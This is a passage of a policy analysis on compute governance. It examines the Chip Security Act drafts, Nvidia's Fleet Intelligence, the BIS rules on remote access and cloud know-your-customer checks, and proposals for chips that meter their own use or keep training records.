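The first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before it went abroad. The requirement would also have applied when someone later moved a chip to another foreign country or transferred it within one, so it would have covered resellers as well as exporters.

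The bill did not specify how to verify a chip's location. It defined a *chip security mechanism* as any security mechanism that is physical or works through software, firmware or hardware. The location check only had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so it did not require anyone to invent new ones.

Companies with an export licence also had to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that an unauthorised user had it, or that somebody had tampered with it.

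Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments had to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change how an illegally acquired chip works. They also had to estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism. If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, the department had two years from the assessment to make it compulsory.

The bill's opening section also offered an incentive, suggesting that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with larger shipments to more countries.

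### How audits became an alternative to tracking

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency. The committee's text was milder than the Senate's. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the committee text's main provisions. The deadline is now one year, and chips no longer need location verification specifically, only some mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

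In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, drafted a further version to add to the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Company statements.** An American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce trusts periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal.
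- **Location signals.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server, which limits how far away it can be.
- **Anything else** that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but a company makes them, and no chip has to sign anything.

This is a bigger change than the longer deadline. The Senate bill closely followed the first step of Lessig's argument because it required companies to equip the product itself for tracing. Since an audit leaves the chip unchanged, Commerce could satisfy the later versions without any chip reporting its location, although it could also choose to require signals.

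There are good reasons for allowing a choice. Trade associations had objected that many data centres are isolated from the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that those sites can comply through audits and company statements. Audits also need no new software. But they have the same weaknesses as other inspections, and Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date in advance can make sure the chips are in place that day.

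| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What it requires | Location verification | A mechanism that can reveal diversion | The same, if consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | When a licence holder has credible information | Whenever a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require the same reports |
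| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three |
| Making them compulsory | Commerce must, if appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |
| Record of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That may be right, but the association's public letter against the bill came too late to explain the first change. In July 2025, eight months before the letter, a U.S. House redraft had already moved the deadline to one year and added on-site audits. A month later, a draft for the previous year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), still made location verification compulsory. The deadline therefore lengthened well before the central requirement weakened.

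### What happens when a chip does not answer

The committee version was stricter than the original in one respect. The Senate bill required a licence holder to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong, and a chip that stopped responding would often not meet that standard. The committee told Commerce to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

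This shifts the burden of proof, because a smuggled chip is most likely to go silent, and under the committee's rule silence is enough to start an inquiry. The rule would also cause false alarms. At the fault rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 of them annually. The operator would have to explain each one, or BIS would receive a report about it. That seems manageable for one site, but BIS would receive reports from many and would need enough staff to tell broken chips from stolen ones.

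Huizenga's amendment changed this rule from one that "includes" a reporting requirement to one that "may include" it. If Commerce left the requirement out, a company could run the checks, notice that chips had disappeared and have no specific duty under the rule to report the failed checks. This could weaken the system more than any of the other changes in wording.

### A register that Commerce may keep

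Location checks depend on a register of exported chips that lists each chip's location and current user. All the versions allow Commerce to keep this register, but none requires it to. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI.

The June amendment expanded Commerce's power to demand information for the record. The Senate bill let it demand this only from licence holders, while the amendment covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or distributing a chip that is going abroad. That would help with chips that pass through several resellers, since the original exporter may not know who has them now. Commerce could therefore choose to build something close to a vehicle register, though a later administration could stop maintaining it.

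### Exceptions and limits

The June amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion. An American cloud provider with data centres in Japan might only have to certify its stock, while a little-known company in a higher-risk country would have to accept location signals. This is sensible if officials judge the risk well, but it also means that readers can learn little from the text of the law about how closely any given company will be tracked.

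Commerce could waive the requirements entirely only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

Several other limits protect the industry. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Companies that manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, have duties only if they also design the chips. The amendment also does not cover chips inside the United States, so the chips that a smuggler buys there and secretly ships abroad may lack tracking features.

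The clause on kill switches means only that this law does not direct Commerce to require them, and another line leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers untouched. That is narrower than a ban, which is how the Action Fund describes a similar clause in an earlier draft. The limit on hardware matters more in practice. Updated firmware may be enough for a basic delay check, but Commerce could not use this provision to require a better enclosure for the chip's private key.

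The June amendment also drops verifying a chip's workload and altering illegally acquired chips from the subjects that the Senate bill listed for officials to study. The proposal was now more clearly about location.

### The route through the defence bill

Supporters attached the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress passes this bill almost every year, so a measure inside it does not need a separate majority. Lawmakers had begun adding three export-control measures to the bill by July 2026, when China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. The House published it as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act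 for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

That text includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress had not yet passed it on 9 December, though the newspaper expected a vote within days. The June amendment is good evidence of where the drafting was heading, but Commerce's duties will depend on the wording of the December bill.

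Under the June amendment's timetable, enactment in mid-December 2026 would give Commerce until about July 2027 to report its recommendations, until September to propose regulations and until December to require the first mechanisms. Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce chose to require them at all, might not become compulsory until December 2030, although Commerce could act sooner.

A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. But in November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, came under investigation over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer that prosecutors are examining for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Senators questioned Huang at a public hearing in early December. Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate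 Banking Committee, approved the three measures for the defence bill. According to The Business Times, criticism of Huang helped push lawmakers to back them.

A House committee had already backed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March, so the scandal explains only the last stage of the bill's progress. Even so, this looks like the pattern Lessig saw in the PATRIOT Act, whose text was ready before the crisis.

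### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia introduced this tool in 2025 to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

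Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free and open source. In May, Nvidia advertised that the tool shows operators their GPUs around the world, monitors the health of the systems and uses cryptography to check the integrity of the chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Most of this is useful to an honest operator with thousands of GPUs, which gives customers a reason to install it, whereas the Clipper chip offered its buyers no comparable benefit.

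Nvidia's announcement did not say how precisely the tool locates a chip or whether customers can switch it off. Whoever administers a server can usually stop software running on it, and with open code a programmer can also change what the software does. A modified version still could not forge a chip's signature without the chip's key, but it could withhold reports. The requirement is therefore probably only as strong as Nvidia's response when a customer stops reporting. Nvidia could, for example, refuse to sell that customer more chips, but it has not committed to any particular penalty.

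The coverage is also fairly small. On the assumptions used earlier, about 32,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the 100,000 GPUs covered would be enough for about three such runs at once. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, which is more than the number covered. The new requirement will raise that number, but it leaves out American cloud providers, other kinds of customer and every chip that Nvidia did not make.

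### The argument over whether it can work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, and warned that tracking would make American chip companies less competitive.

Nvidia's representatives apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that they responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and notes that nobody at Nvidia put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account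 would not settle much on its own, because he wants his bill to pass, but it fits with Nvidia's decision two and a half weeks later to require a whole class of customers to use a tool for verifying location.

The Action Fund argues most confidently that location checks are feasible. It quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to the prototypes on H100 chips. It also complains that the trade groups oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. It suggests that the industry may be resisting because chip makers earn money on every chip they sell, including those that smugglers later divert.

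Much of the disagreement comes from using "feasible" both for whether an AI chip can take part in a location check and for whether such checks would work in practice. A chip can certainly take part, and the association's "potentially infeasible" looks hard to defend on that point after Nvidia's announcement. "Untested" is a fairer description of the checks, because nobody has shown how they would perform across thousands of sites or against owners who try to cheat. Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who had their own reasons to want it.

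The Action Fund's complaint about the catch-22 still holds, because only deployment can show how location signals perform at scale. Allowing audits as an alternative helps, because Commerce could then introduce the signals in a few countries first, compare them with inspections, and extend them to other countries if the two agree.

The Action Fund also argues that tracking would help exports. If the US government can't tell where chips go, it has to restrict sales to whole regions or accept smuggling. With tracking, verified customers could buy more. This depends on Commerce relaxing its controls for them, and the Senate bill and the June amendment call only for recommendations on doing so.

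### What is making companies comply

The Act is not in force, so it cannot have directly caused any tracking so far. Two other pressures toward tracking already exist, and both depend on customers' need to keep buying chips.

One factor is Nvidia's market power. A neocloud that refuses Fleet Intelligence risks losing access to the dominant supplier of data-centre GPUs. But Nvidia had this power throughout 2025 and most of 2026 without using it to make the tool compulsory, so market power alone doesn't explain the change.

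The other is export licensing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts remote access to chips and requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get sales approved. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

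Licensing is probably the main source of pressure, and the threat of legislation probably explains why Nvidia moved when it did. Nvidia made its announcement two weeks after the Commerce rule and just before Huang's testimony, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the company also had a damaged reputation to repair.

Export licensing did little to promote the Clipper chip, partly because customers could get encryption elsewhere. It is more effective for AI chips because the targets are foreign buyers, who need the exports and have few good substitutes for Nvidia's best chips. It will become less effective if Chinese or other foreign chips become competitive, and the June amendment includes a waiver for that situation.

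A statute would still add a good deal, because it would apply to Nvidia's competitors and prevent Nvidia from quietly dropping tracking once Congress lost interest. Under the June amendment, breaking the rules would carry the same penalties as other export-control violations. A statute would also reduce a conflict of interest, since Nvidia currently polices customers it profits from.

Licensing works best on companies that want to buy openly again. A front company that plans to buy one large shipment and disappear can promise to run Fleet Intelligence, get its licence and then switch the tool off. To catch the company, BIS would need to find out quickly that the chips had stopped sending data, and Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce decide whether anyone has to report that.

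## How cloud providers identify who is using AI chips

Someone who could not have bought an AI chip can still use it remotely while it stays where its export licence requires. For example, a company in Malaysia could buy 1,000 AI chips, install them and answer every location check honestly. It could then rent them to a developer in Shanghai, who uploads data over the internet and downloads a finished model. A location check would find nothing wrong because the chips have not moved. To learn who is using them, a government needs to know who the cloud provider's customers are.

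### Renting what a company cannot buy

For most of the past two decades, American export rules allowed cloud providers to sell computing capacity to foreigners. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that such sales were outside its rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly held that letting foreigners use software on American servers was not an "export", provided they could not download it.

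The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By August 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

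In November some of these companies hurried to reserve capacity before the rules changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which three unnamed people said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity and that other companies had already contacted data centre operators.

### How a know-your-customer scheme works

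*Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks come from banking, where they help to detect money laundering. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed them for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Heim and other colleagues worked out the cloud provider's role more fully in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A scheme of this kind has four steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The provider asks who the customer is and who owns it, then checks the answers against company registers, payment details and other records. If another company owns the customer, the provider follows the chain upwards.
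2. **Measure the compute.** The provider multiplies the number of chips by the hours of use to get *chip-hours*, and can convert these into FLOP.
3. **Compare the result with a threshold.** Most customers rent far too little to reach it, and the provider needs to do nothing more about them.
4. **Act on the result.** Depending on the law and the customer, the provider reports the use to the government, applies for a licence or refuses the business.

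For example, a customer that rents 3,200 H100s for 90 days uses about 6.9 million chip-hours. The chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or about 10^25 at the 40% of full speed assumed earlier. The provider can therefore calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation from the bill alone, and could estimate the actual amount better with data on how busy the chips were.

Egan and Heim thought regulating access to compute could be more precise than regulating chip sales. A government can limit how much compute a customer uses, and a provider can suspend access at any time, whereas a buyer keeps a chip even after losing the government's trust. This advantage is an argument for allowing some supervised rental to restricted countries, but it depends on the provider being honest and the government having some power over the provider.

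They also wanted the government to adjust the threshold over time, so that the scheme covered the most advanced developers without burdening everyone else. Banks check even their smallest customers, so a compute scheme with a high threshold would be much less intrusive than the banking scheme it is modeled on.

### What a provider can infer without reading the work

Cloud customers often have trade secrets in their code and data, so they would object to a provider reading them. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the provider mostly does not need to. The provider can use information it largely already has to estimate how much compute a customer has used and whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

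Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, which type, and for how long. A customer that wants thousands of chips in one place with the fastest available connections between them is probably planning a large training run, because those connections cost extra and most other work doesn't need them.

Network traffic helps distinguish training from use by the public. During training, the chips exchange results after every step, so traffic is heavy inside the cluster but light to and from the outside. A chatbot has the reverse pattern, with a constant stream of small requests from outside that increases when its users are awake.

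Cloud providers can also check how power use changes over time. A training run draws a lot of electricity day and night for weeks, with brief dips when chips wait for one another or save their progress, while a chatbot's power use rises and falls with demand.

These signs have become harder to interpret as training methods have changed. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers for the developer's software to score, which looks partly like training and partly like ordinary use. A customer could also disguise its usage pattern by running pointless calculations, though it would have to pay for them. These records don't show a model's purpose either, since a large weather model and a large language model can produce similar bills.

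The provider also sees less if the customer rents whole machines and controls all the software on them. It may have no data on how busy each chip is, but it still knows how many chips there are and how much power they draw. The provider can therefore establish the quantity of computing power fairly easily and make a reasonable guess at the type of work, but it usually has to learn the purpose from the customer.

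### American rules from 2021 to early 2026

The American government first tried to identify cloud customers because foreign hackers had been renting American servers to carry out attacks. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

Commerce published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. It would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. By then Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added a duty specific to AI, so the proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers that trained large models with the potential to assist cyberattacks.

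The proposal had not taken effect when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to require the AI reports, but left in place the 2021 order and its instruction to identify foreign customers.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, limited how much computing power most countries could import, and added controls on the parameters of some advanced closed models. Operators that passed a government review could import chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

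BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, a set of questions and answers on the rule, shows that such a review could involve different companies that own the building, own the chips, guard the site and use the computing power. BIS wanted the chips' owner to apply, so the user was again involved only indirectly.

After industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

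On 12 January 2026, the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In the legal commentary *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expected that cloud companies would need to check their customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions.

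The Act would let BIS make rules, so customers would notice little until BIS did so. As of 4 December, the Act had still not become law, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) listed it in *No Red Flags* among the legislation they expected next.

### Who counts as a restricted customer

BIS had acted without waiting for the Senate. Its interim final rule on remote access, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. (The rule uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as an executive order now requires of US agencies.)

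The rule restricts computing power for companies headquartered in Macau or in *Country Group D:5*, the American list of more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. It also covers any company whose *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of these places. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

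BIS already applied this test to companies that buy chips. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever had a gap. The November rule extends the test from buyers to renters, which BIS calls "a logical extension of existing controls".

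The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not on nationality or the user's physical location. This makes it much easier to apply than a test based on each user's location, which a VPN can hide. A company cannot move its headquarters as easily, but it can arrange its ownership so that the headquarters is hard to identify.

### How much compute is significant

A licence is necessary only if a data centre provides a "significant" amount of compute to restricted companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP). For one chip,

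TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The number of H100s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750.

Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so some 330 of them are enough.

This threshold is low by the standards of the leading developers. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If they used as much power per chip as Amazon's cluster, they would draw a little under 1 megawatt, so officials are unlikely to spot such a customer from permits or satellite images.

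The Diffusion Rule had been less strict for small buyers outside the embargoed countries. They could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an ordinary licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That was equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute rather than how much computation they have done. The threshold therefore covers customers who run a finished model as well as those who train one, which avoids one weakness of the laws based on training compute. BIS names both uses as reasons for the rule.

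The count covers a single data centre or a group of linked data centres that share resources and balance work as one system. A provider can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and joining them with a fast cable. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping restricted customers' computing power separate from everyone else's, and comment to BIS on how BIS should calculate the total.

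### What suppliers and data centres have to do

The rule works through the chips, so a licence application usually starts with the company that ships them.

| Situation | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| A supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre that will serve restricted companies above the threshold | Licence before shipment |
| A data centre starts serving them above the threshold later | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence |
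| A data centre already served them above the threshold before the rule | Licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue |
| A restricted company uses the computing power for a commercial recommender system | No licence under the remote-access control |

BIS decides licence applications case by case. The rule covers access that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly, so it applies even when a contractor trains a model on the company's behalf. It also covers controlled chips built into foreign-made servers.

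Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. Under this KYC duty, a provider has to investigate who owns its customer, find out where the ultimate parent is headquartered and measure how much compute the customer can use.

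Egan and Heim's scheme would have providers report large users so that the government could follow AI development in general, whereas under the BIS rule a provider mainly gives the government information when applying for a licence. A customer headquartered in London could rent 100,000 chips without triggering the rule's remote-access control, provided it is not working for a restricted company.

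The exemption for *recommender systems*, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people, is hard to apply in practice. Online shops and social media companies use a great many chips for this work, which BIS considers less dangerous, but the same chips can train a language model the next day. Traffic from millions of shoppers would support a customer's claim to be running a recommender, but training a new recommender can look much like training any other model. A provider that relies on the exemption may therefore need more than billing data.

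### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

Chips for companies with American headquarters, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transactions to BIS. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor would need one. One reason for the exemption is that American-owned providers are easier to punish, but their customers are no easier to identify.

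BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against governments that tolerate evasion. This gives countries like Malaysia and Singapore their own reason to investigate local providers, but it might equally persuade some governments to look for another chip supplier.

### Hidden owners, resellers and split orders

Any scheme based on identity depends on customers giving their real identities. A Chinese company could set up a firm abroad in a friendly investor's name, or control one by contract without owning any of it. Company registers often record only the legal owner. Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer that prosecutors are examining, is based in Singapore, so a supplier would have learned little from its address alone.

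BIS tells providers to look for every kind of ownership and control, which is broader than the headquarters test. Another BIS rule, from 2025, would extend restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). So a provider may have to trace one customer's owners more thoroughly than the law requires for another.

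Resale causes a similar problem. A data centre may rent 2,000 chips to a British software company that rents them on to others. The data centre can check the British company's ownership and monitor power use, but only the reseller knows who the users are. The rule covers the final customer because it includes indirect access. In practice, the data centre needs a contract that requires the reseller to identify its customers, and a way to check that the reseller does so.

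A customer can also split its order among several providers. Suppose a restricted company rents 740 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, none of which has another restricted customer. Each provider is below the threshold, but the company has 3,700 chips in total, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about 78 days. Someone would need all five providers' records to notice this.

Splitting work across providers suits small experiments and running trained models better than a single large training run, because separate providers lack fast connections between their chips. A government could detect more splitting by requiring providers to report customers well below the threshold to a central register, but the register would then list many ordinary companies under no suspicion, which was also a problem with Europe's data retention rules.

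These weaknesses matter most when a provider would rather not know that a customer is breaking the rules. Providers earn money from suspicious customers, so they have a reason not to look closely. The main deterrent is that a provider caught breaking the rules could lose its supply of chips.

So far suppliers seem to take that risk seriously. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would get no GPUs if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. This is stricter than the rule, which allows rental below the threshold and, with a licence, above it. A complete ban is easier for sellers to check than a TPP count, but it also shuts out lawful customers, including those that BIS deliberately exempted.

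The research company SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That suggests a large early effect on legal rental, but some of the business may return under licences or other names. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. If so, the rule could increase demand for smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already ended up in China.

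### Whether BIS has the authority and the staff

BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover selling cloud computing, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's powers. A provider challenging the November rule could argue that BIS has taken a power Congress has not yet granted.

BIS can answer that the rule regulates chips, which are plainly within its powers, and not the cloud service itself. Export law has long allowed BIS to require a licence based on how a buyer will use a product, and it also treats a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad as a transfer. On that reading, renting chips to a restricted company is a new use of them, and the 2009 opinion remains partly intact.

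This is a fairly strong answer for future shipments, because the supplier can refuse to sell. It is weaker for a foreign data centre operator that bought its chips legally and had restricted customers before the rule. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS warns that such operators must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, because an operator that wants to buy more chips will probably not go to court over its current customers.

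The rule also took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows this. The law also exempts such rules from most of the usual court review, so they are harder to challenge. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

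The rule is also limited to chips in foreign data centres, because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia would fall under the 2021 order or the Remote Access Security Act instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the Act is meant to clarify that BIS can regulate some of this access, and that enforcing it would require more KYC-style checks. A statute would also last longer than the November rule, which a later administration could withdraw as this one withdrew Biden's rule.

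Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. This doubt is serious because the threshold is low (a site with 750 H100s is small) and BIS would have to understand ownership records from many countries. BIS may not have designed this task, since its announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

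Providers and chip sellers do most of the checking, just as internet providers match an address to a subscriber. BIS could concentrate on the few dozen largest foreign data centres and on customers that appear suddenly with no business history. That would probably catch big, careless arrangements. Finding a well-disguised customer with a few hundred chips would require investigators who can compare the records of several providers. The licence requirement for five more countries will also take up staff time.

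## Chips that record or limit their own use

A cloud provider can measure how much computing its customers do, but a company that owns its chips has no provider to do this. A regulator has to trust the company's figures, send inspectors or get the information from the chips. Engineers have proposed chips that record how much computing they do, store evidence of what they were used to train, stop when a licence runs out, or automatically check whether agreed rules are being followed. Most of these proposals are still only designs.

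### Counting what a chip computes

The simplest proposal is a meter. The chip measures how much computation it does, signs the total with its private key, and either sends the result to the regulator or stores it for an inspector. The regulator can then compare the total with what the company reported.

A chip's use can be measured in clock cycles or in operations. Clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, measure how long the chip was running, including time spent waiting for data, while operations measure the work it did. If a chip averages 40% of its maximum operations per cycle, a regulator who converts its clock cycles into FLOP at the maximum rate will get a figure 2.5 times too high.

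Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Using them would be the cheapest way to start. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter against someone who wants to cheat. They are better suited to domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

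Even an accurate meter does not show which model a chip was working on. Suppose 32,000 H100s each record 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days. They may have trained one model with 10^26 FLOP, trained a thousand small ones, or run a chatbot. To apply a training threshold, the regulator also needs to know which chips worked together and what they produced.

### Comparing chips with a training record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find this out. (Chinchilla is a language model.) During training, each chip holds part of the model's parameters in its memory, and these numbers keep changing as the model learns. The scheme uses them as evidence:

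1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and copies the parameters to the owner's storage. It also computes a *hash* of them, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, because nobody can practically find different data with the same hash. The chip keeps the hash.
2. The owner keeps a training record with the data, the settings and regular copies of the whole model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
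4. For each hash, the owner supplies the matching parameters and the training record that explains them. The inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training and see whether they get roughly the same result.
5. If the record holds up, it shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it, so the inspectors can tell whether it broke a rule.

Because copies are made at random times, the owner can't swap in a harmless model just before one is made. The two sides would rerun the training on a computer cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors wouldn't need to see the company's data or code.

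Step 4 is the weakest. Two runs of the same training never match exactly because the hardware varies slightly, so inspectors have to accept near matches, and a cheater could try to fabricate a record close enough to pass. Other researchers had already fooled earlier checks of this type, and Shavit left the search for a provably secure one to future work. The firmware also has to find the parameters in memory and distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. Until someone solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from the scheme.

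### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. As with requests to return random chips, if 1% of chips break the rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one offender. But the calculation rests on more assumptions here:

- The inspectors have a complete register and choose from it at random. They will never pick a chip that is not on the list.
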